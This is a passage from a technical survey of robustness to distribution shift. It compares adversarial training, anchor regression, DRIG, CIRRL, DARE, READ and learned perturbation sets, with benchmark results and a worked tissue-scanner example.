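| B, second, after patching | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

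Both patched states now count as A, as intended. But the first gets its positive score entirely from unit 3, which is inactive for all four natural states. If we move this patched state to the nearest point on the line between the two natural A states, unit 3 switches off and the score returns to 0.

The effect can also stay hidden until the context changes. An extended version of the network has another input that can push the prediction towards a third class, C. In natural states, the prediction becomes C only when this input exceeds 1, but in the patched state 0.75 is enough. Tests that keep the input below 0.75 would not reveal any difference.

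Adversarial training on features searches for changes that raise the loss, so it can exploit pathways that the training data leaves inactive. The worst-case loss may then reflect behaviour that no natural input triggers, and training uses capacity to suppress it. But a new kind of input might activate one of these pathways, so a developer cannot dismiss every such failure as unrealistic.

Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that pulls each altered state towards the average of natural states with the same intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a mild penalty brought altered states closer to natural ones without making the interventions less accurate.

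They also tested a version of the penalty on artificial data with ten classes. They learned intervention directions on one group of classes and applied them to another. Across 30 training runs, larger distances from natural states during training went with lower accuracy on the second group, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy. The runs shared a simple artificial task and differed in training method, so the correlation may not extend to large networks. It also concerns the accuracy of interventions, not a classifier's accuracy on new data.

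### The baseline for natural shifts

Comparing models under natural shifts requires care because some models are more accurate everywhere. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that, for many shifts, accuracy on shifted data rises nearly linearly with accuracy on the original test data. Where this holds, any method that raises ordinary accuracy would also raise accuracy under shift, without making the model more robust than its ordinary accuracy predicts.

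Researchers therefore fit a line to a group of models and measure how far a given model lies above or below it. If the line predicts 65% accuracy on shifted data and the model reaches 67%, its effective robustness is 2 percentage points.

This correction is particularly important for adversarially trained models because adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that newer robust models have narrowed the accuracy gap to ordinary models but not closed it. The gap is especially large on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images. A robust model may therefore be less accurate than an ordinary model under a natural shift and still lie above the line.

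### Correlations across 706 image models

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 image classifiers, nearly all adversarially trained in pixel space. Of these, 635 were trained on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) with one of two standard limits on pixel changes, and 56 were trained on ImageNet (1,000 classes). The remaining 15 had other kinds of robust training. An earlier benchmark had found linear trends, but Li and colleagues considered its 39 models and three shifts too few for reliable predictions.

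The shifts included newly collected test sets, artistic renditions of the same classes, and household objects photographed from unusual angles. They also included 15 artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. For each shift, the researchers measured ordinary accuracy and adversarial accuracy, the share of images a model still classified correctly after an attack on the pixels. They then fitted lines relating the original results to the shifted ones and measured the fit with R², the share of the variation that the line explains.

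| Measured on original data | Predicted on shifted data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy | R² above 0.9 for most shifts |
| Adversarial accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | R² above 0.9 for most shifts |
| Accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | No evident correlation on CIFAR-10, weak on ImageNet |
| Adversarial accuracy | Accuracy | No evident correlation on CIFAR-10, weak on ImageNet |

The last row, which bears most directly on natural shifts, shows that a CIFAR-10 model's robustness to pixel attacks only weakly predicted its accuracy on shifted images. This result depends partly on the choice of models. The CIFAR-10 collection included many accurate but not very robust models that Li and colleagues had trained themselves, while most of the ImageNet models came from public sources.

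Robustness also declined under shift. The model with the highest adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 70.7% of the original images under attack, but only 44.4% of the shifted images. Its accuracy without an attack fell less, from 93.2% to 76.0%. On ImageNet, the best model's adversarial accuracy fell from 59.8% to 23.6%. A model that withstands small changes to the training images may therefore fail under equally small changes to images from Q.

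Li and colleagues extended the fitted lines to estimate how a model with 100% adversarial accuracy on the original data would perform on shifted data. Its adversarial accuracy there would average 66% for the more common CIFAR-10 attack and 43% for ImageNet. For fog on ImageNet, a ten-point gain on the original images would bring only about a one-point gain on the foggy ones. These figures assume that the trends continue well beyond the existing models.

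Noise is the most favourable case for pixel robustness because it changes each pixel a little, much as an attack does. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains that increasing the smallest adversarial change needed to fool a network provably increases its robustness to random noise. For many other natural changes, the distance used in the attack doesn't match the way the data change, so the worst-case calculation gives no usable bound. Even Gaussian noise reduced adversarial accuracy by 46 points in one of Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models, though the average loss across the models was 9 points.

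### Limiting changes by feature distance

Robustness in pixel space differs from robustness in feature space. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with image changes limited by a perceptual distance, which compares the features a network computes from two images. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between robustness to one such attack and ordinary pixel robustness was close to zero.

A few models in the study were trained against changes limited by feature distance. Like Volpi and colleagues, the developers changed the pixels, so every perturbed feature vector was reachable. The next table compares two of these models with others on CIFAR-10. Adversarial accuracy refers to the standard pixel attack. The last column shows how many points each model's shifted accuracy is above or below the line that predicts it from ordinary accuracy, and all other figures are percentages.

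| Training | Accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes | 83.4 | 49.4 | 64.6 | −1.1 |
| Distance in the model's own features | 82.4 | 30.4 | 66.3 | +1.4 |
| Distance in the features of AlexNet, a separate network | 71.6 | 28.6 | 57.1 | +2.3 |
| Average loss over four kinds of attack | 86.8 | 39.9 | 70.7 | +1.7 |
| Colour changes | 93.4 | 8.5 | 78.0 | +2.8 |
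| PLAT, a leading method for corrupted images | 94.7 | 0.1 | 80.3 | +4.0 |
| CARD-Deck, the top-ranked method for corrupted images | 96.5 | 1.0 | 83.5 | +5.4 |

Both models trained with feature distance lie above the line, while the model trained on pixel changes lies below it. But the comparison is not controlled, because the pixel model used a smaller network. Two other models, one trained on four kinds of attack and one on colour changes, used the same larger network as the feature-distance models and did about as well relative to the line without using feature distance. Li and colleagues conclude that none of the alternative attack-based defences was significantly better than ordinary pixel training at handling these shifts.

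The two models with the highest accuracy under shift had almost no robustness to the pixel attack. Robustness to that attack is therefore not necessary for high accuracy on shifted images, at least for this mix of natural shifts and corruptions.

There is much less evidence about feature space than about pixel space, because the study included only ten CIFAR-10 models trained for robustness to other kinds of attack. The digit experiment by Volpi and colleagues adds little because it did not isolate the effect of feature distance.

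### How robustness can increase reliance on the background

Adversarial training can even make a model worse at handling certain natural shifts. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed linear regression with two kinds of features. Core features determine the target, while spurious features are merely correlated with it. If an attacker can change the input by at most ε, the average squared error under attack is

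c₂·σ² + (c₁·σ + ε·‖θ‖)².

Here σ² is the ordinary average squared error, θ is the vector of model weights, ‖θ‖ is its dual norm, and c₁ and c₂ are about 0.80 and 0.36. A larger ε increases the penalty on large weights relative to ordinary error. With Euclidean distance, spreading weight across correlated features reduces the norm, so training shifts some weight onto spurious features. The same effect gave the robust head in the tissue example weights of (0.84, 0.16) instead of (1, 0).

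If the attacker's limit applies to each feature separately, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, and spreading the weights across features brings no such benefit. DRO then favors the spurious features only if their scale is larger than that of the core features. Suppose in the simplified tissue data z2 is 10 or −10 instead of 1 or −1. With distance measured this way and an average movement budget of 0.5, the head (1, 0) has a worst-case loss of 0.50, while the head (0, 0.1), which uses only the scanner's style, has a worst-case loss of 0.45, so DRO selects it. When a new scanner removes the correlation between style and diagnosis, that head is wrong on half the images.

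Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with ordinary networks of the same architectures. The robust networks covered two architectures, two ways of measuring pixel changes and five limits on the size of those changes. On images with artificial corruptions, both robust and ordinary networks lost accuracy roughly in proportion to their accuracy on the original images. On ObjectNet, a set of images of household objects in unusual settings, the robust networks lost disproportionately more.

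ObjectNet changes rotation and viewpoint as well as background, so the background may not explain the whole loss. ImageNet-9 isolates the background by pasting objects onto new scenes. The researchers compared accuracy on backgrounds from the object's own class with accuracy on random backgrounds. Accuracy dropped more for nine of the ten robust networks trained with Euclidean distance than for their ordinary counterparts, and for five of the ten trained with a limit on each pixel. In the most extreme reported comparison, random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms for a robust network and 9.7% for an ordinary one.

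On Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues froze the feature maps and trained only a new linear head. When birds appeared against the unusual background, all ten networks robustly trained against pixel changes bounded in Euclidean distance lost more accuracy than ordinary networks, as did six of the ten trained against changes with a limit on each pixel. This shows that a head trained on a robust network's features can still rely on the background. It does not test perturbations in feature space, because the frozen features came from robust training in pixel space.

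Moayeri and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, adding a slight colour tint to CIFAR-10 images that was correlated with the class. The stronger this correlation, the better the networks withstood attacks, as long as the test images had the same correlation. High robustness on data from P can therefore depend on a pattern that disappears under Q. Wang, Pan and Wang, in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, also warn that greater reliance on spurious features can harm underrepresented groups.

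### Gains outside the certified set

If a robustly trained model does better than an ordinary one on images from a new hospital, this doesn't show that the shift was within the radius used in training. In the tissue example, the head that DRO chose at a radius of 0.2, (1, 0), has an average hinge loss of 0 on the new scanner, compared with 0.25 for the original head. But the new scanner's distribution is at a distance of 0.6 from the training data, three times the radius.

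Robust training helped here because it happened to remove the weight on the scanner's style. The guarantee does not explain the improvement. At a radius of 0.6, the bound on the new head's loss is 0.60, which is vacuous, even though the actual loss is 0.

Standard image experiments have the same gap between the radius and the shift. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). Raising every value by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 moves the image by 0.55 in Euclidean distance, which exceeds the limit of 0.5 in the study by Li and colleagues. Newly collected photographs do not correspond to particular training images, and the distance between their distribution and the training distribution may be much larger than that limit. A robust model's accuracy on such photographs depends on how well it generalizes and does not follow from its certificate.

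Differences in training data can also produce a gain in accuracy under shift. Li and colleagues report one comparison between networks with the same architecture, adversarially trained with and without extra real images. The extra images raised adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57.2% to 66.0% and accuracy under shift from 67.0% to 73.2%. Across such models, the two measures would rise together even if robustness had no effect on accuracy under shift.

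Even when a shift falls inside the set, the robust model is not guaranteed to improve on the ordinary one. The bound limits the robust model's loss, but the ordinary model may have an even lower loss on that distribution.

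## Limiting shifts with a model of how the data arise

A Euclidean ball allows the disease signal to shift as much as the scanner's style, even if new scanners change only the style. A developer with data from several scanners or hospitals can improve on this by finding which directions vary between them. Several statistical methods build the ambiguity set from these differences.

Most guarantees of this kind assume a structural causal model, a set of equations that computes each variable from its causes plus random noise. A shift adds a term to the noise of one or more variables, which also changes the variables that depend on them. The equations stay the same in training and deployment. The training data come from several environments, such as hospitals or laboratory batches, each with its own shift.

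### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, predict a number Y from inputs X with a linear model with weights b. The anchor is a variable that nothing else in the model influences. Suppose it records the environment. The prediction error Y − b·X then has two parts, the average error in that environment and each case's deviation from that average. Anchor regression chooses the b that minimizes

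(average squared deviation within environments) + γ · (average squared environment mean error).

At γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares, which is ERM with squared error. A larger γ puts more weight on errors that differ between environments.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that for every b, this quantity is exactly a worst-case risk. In a linear causal model, the prediction error is w·(ε + v), where ε is the noise, v is the shift and w depends on b. The noise averages zero and is independent of the shift, so the average squared error is E[(w·ε)²] + E[(w·v)²]. The ambiguity set allows every shift v that satisfies, in every direction u,

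E[(u·v)²] ≤ γ · (average squared shift in direction u across the training environments).

The second term can therefore reach at most γ times its training value. The training data determine the shape of the set, which γ then scales.

In one of their examples, the anchor A is 1 or −1, which could stand for two laboratory batches, and a hidden variable H influences both X and Y:

X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise.

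H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal effect of X on Y is 1, but a larger weight predicts better in training because X also carries information about H. In deployment, X shifts by a fixed amount t instead of by A, and the mean squared error is (3 − b)² + (1 + t²)(1 − b)² + 1. The table gives this error for four values of γ.

| γ | Weight on X | Error with no shift | Error at t = 1.8 | Error at t = 5 |
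|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Infinite (causal effect) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

At γ = 5, the guarantee covers shifts of up to √5 (about 2.24), and the worst-case error is 4.43. The causal weight is equally accurate at any shift in X, but it is better only when the shift exceeds about 3.5. Simulations in *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (2025) showed a similar trade-off. Random changes to the causal system hurt an ordinary regression model mostly in its worst cases, while a model that followed the causal graph stayed stable.

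The causal weight also doesn't protect against shifts in the hidden variable H. In a second example, where the anchor acts on H, Rothenhäusler and colleagues found that the causal weight did worse than least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift. Anchor regression can handle such a shift if the training environments also differed in H.

### Using changes in spread

Anchor regression learns only from differences between environment averages. If two scanners have the same average style but one is much more variable, anchor regression does not extend its protection to style. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, use differences in spread as well. Their method, DRIG, minimizes

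reference loss + γ · (weighted average of each environment's loss minus the reference loss).

The reference environment has noise no larger in any direction than that of the others. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.0 in the reference environment and 1.2 and 1.6 in two others. With equal weights, the average excess over the reference loss across all three environments is 0.27, so at γ = 5 the worst-case loss is 2.33. Group DRO would give a worst-case loss of 1.6, the highest seen in training, and would offer no protection against larger shifts.

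The set behind this formula allows the noise in any direction to be as large as its level in the reference environment plus γ times its average increase in the other environments. With only two environments, anchor regression can protect against shifts in at most two directions, while DRIG can protect against shifts in every direction if every variable is noisier in the second environment than in the first.

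Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on predicting the activity of one gene from nine others, using data from cells in which researchers had altered one gene at a time. They trained it on 11,485 unaltered cells and ten environments of 100 to 500 cells, each with a different one of the ten genes altered. From hundreds of other environments, in which the altered gene was not among the ten, they chose the 50 where least squares did worst as the test set. DRIG's worst error across these 50 fell as γ rose and levelled off above about 5. It was lower than that of anchor regression, and group DRO did worse than both.

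Shen and colleagues also predicted patients' heart rates two to three days after admission to intensive care. They trained the models on 784 patients from four American regions and tested them on 67 patients from a Boston hospital outside the training data. DRIG had a lower error than least squares, but anchor regression and group DRO did not. No region met the condition for a reference environment, although they prove that a weaker condition is enough. The result is only suggestive because the test set was small and came from one hospital.

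Without data from the new hospital, the developer has to choose γ from knowledge of the field, just like the radius of a ball.

### Robust regression on learned features

Both methods are linear in the inputs, which makes them unsuitable for pixels. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) replaces the linear model with decision trees. Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, keep the linear model but apply it to learned features. Their method, CIRRL, assumes that an unknown function converts the input into a few latent variables z, and that z and Y follow a linear causal model:

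(z, Y) = B·(z, Y) + ε + δ_e.

The matrix B contains the causal effects, ε is the noise and δ_e is the shift in environment e. The reference environment has no shift. In deployment, an unseen shift v replaces δ_e, while B and the unknown function stay the same.

CIRRL has three steps:

1. Train an encoder that compresses each input into features and a decoder that generates inputs from features and random noise. The decoder's outputs should have the same distribution as the real inputs with those features. A third network generates Gaussian features for each environment, and the training loss pulls the encoder's features towards that distribution.
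2. Subtract the reference environment's averages from the features and from Y.
3. Fit a linear head to the features with DRIG.

The encoder only needs to recover z up to an affine transformation, meaning that the learned features are A·z + c for some invertible matrix A and constant vector c. Step 2 removes c. A linear head with weights b on A·z makes the same predictions as one with weights Aᵀb on z, so the learned features allow the same linear models as the true ones.

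DRIG's bound does not depend on the scale of the features, unlike the bound for a ball in feature space. DRIG computes its worst case from the environments' losses, which stay the same when the features are rescaled if the head adjusts to match.

The latent variables are identifiable if the data determine them up to such a transformation. Sola and colleagues rely on existing identifiability theorems, each with its own conditions. One requires Gaussian latent variables in each environment and a piecewise affine, nearly one-to-one function from latent variables to inputs. Another requires that function to be a polynomial. Real images will satisfy such conditions only approximately. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) prove in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* that small violations can be tolerable. If the function nearly preserves distances between neighbouring points, the latent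 variables are still identifiable up to a linear transformation and small errors.

The theorems also assume an ideal encoder. A real encoder is trained only on inputs from the training environments, but a γ above 1 is meant to cover larger shifts than those environments contain. On inputs outside the training range, the encoder's features may no longer be an affine transformation of z, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

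### Directions that never varied

Because the reference environment has no shift, CIRRL's protected set contains exactly the shifts v that satisfy, in every direction u,

E[(u·v)²] ≤ γ · Σ_e ω_e · E[(u·δ_e)²],

where ω_e is the weight of environment e. If no training environment shifted in direction u, the right-hand side is γ · 0 = 0. The set then allows no shift in that direction, whatever the value of γ.

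Suppose the average squared shift across the tissue classifier's training scanners is 0.04 in z2 and zero in z1. At γ = 6.25, the set allows an average squared shift of 0.25 in z2, or a typical shift of 0.5. It allows no shift in z1, however large γ is.

A direction that barely varied is almost as difficult. If the average squared shift in z1 is 0.0001, covering a shift of 0.1 in z1 requires γ = 100. But that γ also allows typical shifts of 2 in z2, which alone makes the bound for the original head vacuous. Because γ scales the whole set, the developer cannot enlarge it in only one direction. Shen and colleagues propose a version of DRIG with a separate setting for each direction, but choosing these settings needs data from the place of deployment.

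The label Y has its own coordinate in v. If Y never shifted in the training environments except through z, the set also excludes every deployment in which Y shifts independently of z, such as when a hospital starts to grade the same tissue more severely.

### Tests of CIRRL

In a simulation, Sola and colleagues generated two latent variables and turned them into ten inputs with a polynomial. They trained on one reference and four shifted environments of 2,000 examples each. The training loss fell sharply from one learned feature to two and then levelled off, correctly indicating two latent variables. On shifted test data, CIRRL had a lower error than ERM and invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features with the same best predictor in every environment. CIRRL's error rose again when γ was too large. The method still performed well when the latent variables in the test data followed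 a skewed distribution, which violates a condition used to prove that no other function has a lower worst-case risk.

In their simulation, Sola and colleagues generated the test shift by scaling up the average second moments of the training shifts, so by design the protected set contains the test shift once γ reaches the scaling factor. The experiment shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but doesn't test whether real shifts satisfy them.

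The second test used the same gene data as DRIG, and the altered genes were not among the ten measured. CIRRL was generally more accurate than ERM and IRM, especially at larger γ, and its performance levelled off once γ exceeded about 10. This time the training loss did not clearly indicate how many features to use. The comparison left out DRIG on the original gene measurements, so it does not show how much the learned features contributed. The results also do not establish that the test shifts were inside the protected set.

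### Ordinary features with a better head

CIRRL trains a special encoder, but features from ordinary training may already be good enough. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, tested this on benchmarks whose environments are different styles or collections of images. They trained a network with ERM on all environments but one, froze its features, and fitted a new linear head using data from every environment, including the one left out. They evaluated it on other images from the left-out environment.

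The new head was about 10 to 15 points more accurate than the best existing methods, which had no access to the left-out environment. It was usually almost as accurate as a whole network trained on all environments, though in a few environments it was about 5 points worse. Features from before the ERM training gave worse results, so the large number of features does not by itself explain the success. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the features are often adequate and that the main difficulty is finding a robust head.

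The experiment shows that a good linear head exists, but finding it took labelled images from the new environment. It also provides little evidence about features that discard a rare disease, because the environments in these benchmarks contain the same classes.

Rosenfeld and colleagues then propose DARE, a method that trains the head without such data. It rescales and rotates each environment's features so that they are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. It then fits one head to the adjusted features from all environments, with the constraint that an environment's average feature vector doesn't affect the prediction. For a new environment, it uses the average of the training adjustments. On the benchmarks, this average was close to the correct adjustment, but estimating the new environment's mean in the same way made accuracy much worse.

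DARE's theory assumes that each environment's features are a linear transformation of shared latent variables, and that the rule linking these variables to the label never changes. The ambiguity set treats directions differently from CIRRL's:

- In directions where the training averages already varied, the adjustment may be wrong by any amount, because the head ignores these directions.
- In other directions, the adjustment may be wrong only as long as the true weights still do better than always predicting zero.
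- The average of the latent variables may have a length of at most ρ.

A further condition limits how far adjustment errors can mix the first two kinds of direction. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that DARE is minimax-optimal over this set, meaning no other predictor has a lower worst-case risk. If the errors do not mix the directions, DARE's worst-case excess loss is (1 + ρ²)·‖β*‖², where β* is the vector of true weights.

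A model that always predicts zero has the same worst-case excess loss, so the guarantee is vacuous. No predictor has a better guarantee, because the set allows adjustments so poor that the true weights are barely useful. When the adjustment is accurate, DARE can do much better than its worst case, since it loses only the information in the directions it ignores.

The next table compares three ways of training a head on the same frozen ERM features. It gives percent accuracy, averaged over the left-out environments of each benchmark.

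| Benchmark | ERM | Group DRO | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.0 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| PACS | 83.9 | 84.1 | 84.9 |
| VLCS | 77.9 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| DomainNet | 40.1 | 40.2 | 42.4 |

DARE improved on ERM by up to about three points. Fitting the head with data from the new environment helped far more, although the two experiments used different baselines.

The constraint on averages could do harm in medicine. If one hospital has far more pneumonia than another, the hospitals' average features also differ along the disease signal, and the constraint would keep the head from using part of that signal.

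If the averages can vary in 20 directions, finding them all takes 20 training environments with linearly independent averages. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that with fewer environments, if most of the variation is in a few directions, the gap between the worst-case risk and its lowest possible value shrinks at a rate of one over the square root of the number of environments.

### Trusting a representation from elsewhere

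A developer with only one environment cannot compare environments but may have outside knowledge of which directions are stable. Wang and colleagues use such knowledge by adding a penalty for moving a trusted representation. In a 2026 revision, they call the method READ, allow several trusted directions, each with its own penalty, and choose the penalties by cross-validation. The penalty for a misleading direction can then be set to zero.

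In the revision, Wang and colleagues also ask whether the method helps in future populations with a different linear relationship between inputs and target, which is a change in the labelling rule. They assume that each population's coefficients are the sum of a shared part within the representation and random variation that is mostly outside it. They then construct a confidence region, a set of coefficients meant to contain the true ones with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

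The extra cost makes the region narrower along the representation and wider in other directions. Wang and colleagues prove that if the coefficients vary little along the representation, this region is more likely than the one from ordinary Wasserstein DRO to contain a future population's coefficients. For small shifts, the result holds even if the representation is slightly wrong.

Wang and colleagues call this property coverage, but it concerns the coefficients, not whether the deployment distribution lies in the ambiguity set. It does not bound the error in a future population. If the shift does not shrink as the sample grows, an ordinary 95% region almost never contains the future coefficients in large samples. They enlarge the region for this case and prove that the extra cost still helps, but they do not claim that the enlarged region reaches 95% coverage.

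In simulated future populations, READ's average squared prediction error was 16.0% lower than the best competing method's and 25.7% lower than ordinary Wasserstein DRO's. These populations followed the assumed model, though with equal variation inside and outside the representation. In another simulation, READ's region contained future coefficients more often than the alternatives did in every setting, but it contained them less often as variation along the representation increased.

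Wang and colleagues also predicted the levels of nine proteins in bone marrow cells from the activity of 400 genes. They derived the representation from four other batches of cells and trained on 360 cells from the target batches. For more than half of the proteins, READ explained at least 10 percentage points more of the variation than ordinary Wasserstein DRO. The test cells came from the same batches as the 360 training cells, so the experiment shows the value of outside data but doesn't test robustness to a new batch.

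### When only the scanner's style can shift

For the tissue classifier, suppose we know that a new scanner can change z2 but not z1. Moving z1 then has an infinite cost, and the loss can rise only through the weight on z2, which is 0.5. At a radius of 0.5, the worst-case hinge loss is at most

0.10 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35.

The classifier is therefore wrong on at most 35% of images, compared with a vacuous bound of 66% for the Euclidean ball of the same radius. The bound now stays informative up to a radius of 0.8 instead of 0.36. CIRRL's set at γ = 6.25 lies inside this set, because an average squared shift of 0.25 in z2 means an average movement of at most 0.5.

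The scanner that makes all four feature combinations equally common also changes only z2, and its distance from the training data is 0.6. For this scanner, the bound is 0.40. The Euclidean ball gives a bound of 0.77, and the actual loss is 0.25.

For the simplified data, DRO over the new set would yield the head (1, 0) at any positive radius, because that head's loss stays at zero however far the style moves.

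These guarantees depend on z1 staying fixed. Suppose the new hospital also uses a weaker stain that fades the disease signal. If z1 moves by an average of 0.5 in the most harmful way, the original head is wrong on up to 47% of the simplified images, so the 35% bound no longer holds. The head (1, 0) also loses its guarantee, because its predictions depend on z1.

A laboratory could test the assumption by scanning the same slides on several scanners and measuring how far z1 moves. Each slide's tissue and diagnosis stay the same, so any movement comes from the scanner. But this test would not show how the weaker stain affects z1, because slides are stained before they are scanned.

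### Checking the other assumptions

Most of the other assumptions have testable consequences, at least for environments that the developer already has.

| Assumption | Possible check | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| New shifts follow directions seen in training (anchor regression, DRIG, CIRRL) | Leave out one environment and find the smallest γ that includes it | A new hospital changes something that never differed before |
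| The causal equations stay the same (anchor regression, DRIG, CIRRL) | Compare the loss in that environment with the bound at that γ | A new treatment changes how a symptom affects the outcome |
| The encoder recovers the latent variables up to an affine transformation (CIRRL) | Train two encoders and test whether an affine transformation converts one set of features into the other | The encoder distorts inputs outside the range of the training data |
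| The average adjustment suits the new environment (DARE) | Compare it with the correct adjustment for unlabelled data from that environment | A new scanner makes two features strongly correlated |
| Coefficients vary little along the representation (READ) | Fit separate models to several populations and compare them | The outside data share a bias that the new population lacks |

A developer can do the first check for CIRRL without knowing the causal matrix B. A shift is in the protected set exactly when the second moments of the features and label, measured after step 2, rise by at most γ times their average rise in training. This bound must hold in every direction, including combinations of features. Without labels, a developer can check it only for the features.

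Suppose leaving out each of five hospitals in turn requires γ values of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 60. The hospital with a γ of 60 probably shifted in a direction that hardly varied among the other four. Training on all five adds that direction to the set, but a sixth hospital could shift in yet another. With small samples, random error makes every direction appear to vary slightly, so a finite γ is weak evidence that the direction really varied.

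The second check can disprove the assumptions but not confirm them. If the loss in the left-out hospital exceeds the bound by more than sampling error can explain, the assumptions about the equations, the encoder or both are wrong. But the loss can also stay below the bound when the equations have changed in a way that happens to do little harm.

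## Learning the perturbation set from observed shifts

Causal methods describe a shift as an addition to a few variables, and fog is hard to describe that way. But we can photograph a street in clear weather and again in fog. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, use such pairs to train a generative model, a network that produces new images. The images it can produce from a given image form that image's perturbation set.

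Their model is a conditional variational autoencoder, which combines three networks. For a clean image x and a shifted image x̃ of the same scene:

- The encoder receives both images and outputs a probability distribution over latent codes, lists of numbers that describe the change.
- The decoder G receives x and a code, and produces a shifted version of x.
- The prior network receives only x, and predicts the average μ(x) and spread σ(x) of the codes for its shifted versions.

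Training reduces the squared error between the decoded image and x̃, along with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior network's prediction. The perturbation set of x is then

S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + σ(x)·u) : ‖u‖ ≤ r }.

The vector u is the offset from the predicted average code, in units of the predicted spread. To add fog to a new scene, one picks a u in the ball of radius r and decodes the resulting code.

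These latent codes belong to the generator and are separate from the classifier's features z. Wong and Kolter train the generator and then fix it, so rescaling the classifier's features cannot make the radius insignificant, as it can with the feature distance of Volpi and colleagues. Every perturbation is also an actual image, so its features are reachable. However, a small change in u can move the classifier's features a long way, and robustness over S(x) does not imply robustness in a ball of the classifier's features.

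The method needs paired examples, which a laboratory can get for the tissue classifier by scanning each slide on two scanners. A change in prevalence or patient mix gives no such pairs, because no patient has a counterpart at the other hospital.

### The coverage theorem

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, certify classifiers over sets of this kind. To argue that the sets contain real shifts, they cite a theorem by Wong and Kolter, which they state as follows. If the generator's training loss is low enough, then with high probability every real pair (x, x̃) has a u that satisfies

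‖u‖ ≤ α and ‖G(x, μ(x) + σ(x)·u) − x̃‖ ≤ β,

where α and β are constants that depend on the training loss.

The proof starts from the encoder's distribution for one pair. Suppose that codes from this distribution have an average squared error of E, and consider a ball around its mean that holds a share p of its probability. If every code in the ball had a squared error above E/p, the overall average would exceed E. Some code in the ball therefore has a squared error of at most E/p. The Kullback-Leibler term limits how far the encoder's mean and spread can differ from the prior network's, which gives a limit on ‖u‖. The result is

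α = B·r_p + √K and β = √(E/p).

Here r_p is the radius of the ball that contains a share p of a standard normal distribution, K is twice the limit on the divergence, and B is a constant of at least 1 that approaches 1 as K shrinks.

A certificate at a radius below α may not cover the real image. Wu and colleagues use eight latent dimensions and verify classifiers at radii of up to 0.5. In eight dimensions, a Euclidean ball of radius 0.5 holds only about one hundred-thousandth of a standard normal distribution. At that radius, the best upper bound the theorem can give on the squared error is therefore about 100,000 times E. The real images may be much closer to the set than this bound, but only measurements could establish that.

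The constant β allows a gap between the decoded image and the real one, so a classifier may be right on every image in S(x) and wrong on the real foggy image nearby. An average error also does not show where the two images differ. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an average squared error of 0.005 could mean an error of 0.07 at every pixel, or five pixels switched between black and white in a 32 by 32 greyscale image. To close the gap, a developer would also have to certify the classifier against pixel changes of size β around each decoded image.

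In Wong and Kolter's proof, the "high probability" is over latent codes, not real pairs, and the conclusion holds for every pair on which E and K are low. Training lowers only the averages of E and K over the training pairs. If E averages 0.005, at most one pair in ten can have an E above 0.05, but those could be the pairs with the densest fog.

The theorem also doesn't limit what else S(x) contains. Wong and Kolter point out that a decoder with very low average error can still produce an arbitrarily bad image from some code in the ball.

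### Training on the learned set

Wong and Kolter choose a radius large enough to include the encoder's average code for every held-out pair. For CIFAR-10 with 12 software-generated corruptions, such as blur, fog and snow, this radius was 28. Half of the codes had a norm below 3.9, and three quarters had a norm below 10.2.

Different corruptions lay at different distances from the centre. A ball of radius 5 contained all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but left out fog, frost and snow. A certificate at radius 5 would therefore not cover fog, even though the generator was trained on foggy images.

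The next table compares four ways of training a classifier, with all figures in percent. The three new corruptions (Gaussian blur, spatter and altered saturation) did not appear in training. The last column gives accuracy when an attacker searches for the most harmful code within a radius of 10.2.

| Training images | The 12 corruptions | Three new corruptions | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 67.0 | 68.1 | 10.1 |
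| Corrupted | 87.7 | 85.0 | 17.8 |
| Random images from the generator | 90.5 | 89.6 | 43.4 |
| Worst-case images from the generator | 90.3 | 89.9 | 55.6 |

Training on worst-case images helped most against attacks that used the same generator. On the new corruptions, it did only 0.3 points better than training on random images from the generator. Most of the gain on these corruptions came from the variety of the generator's images. Each new corruption was also related to some of the training corruptions.

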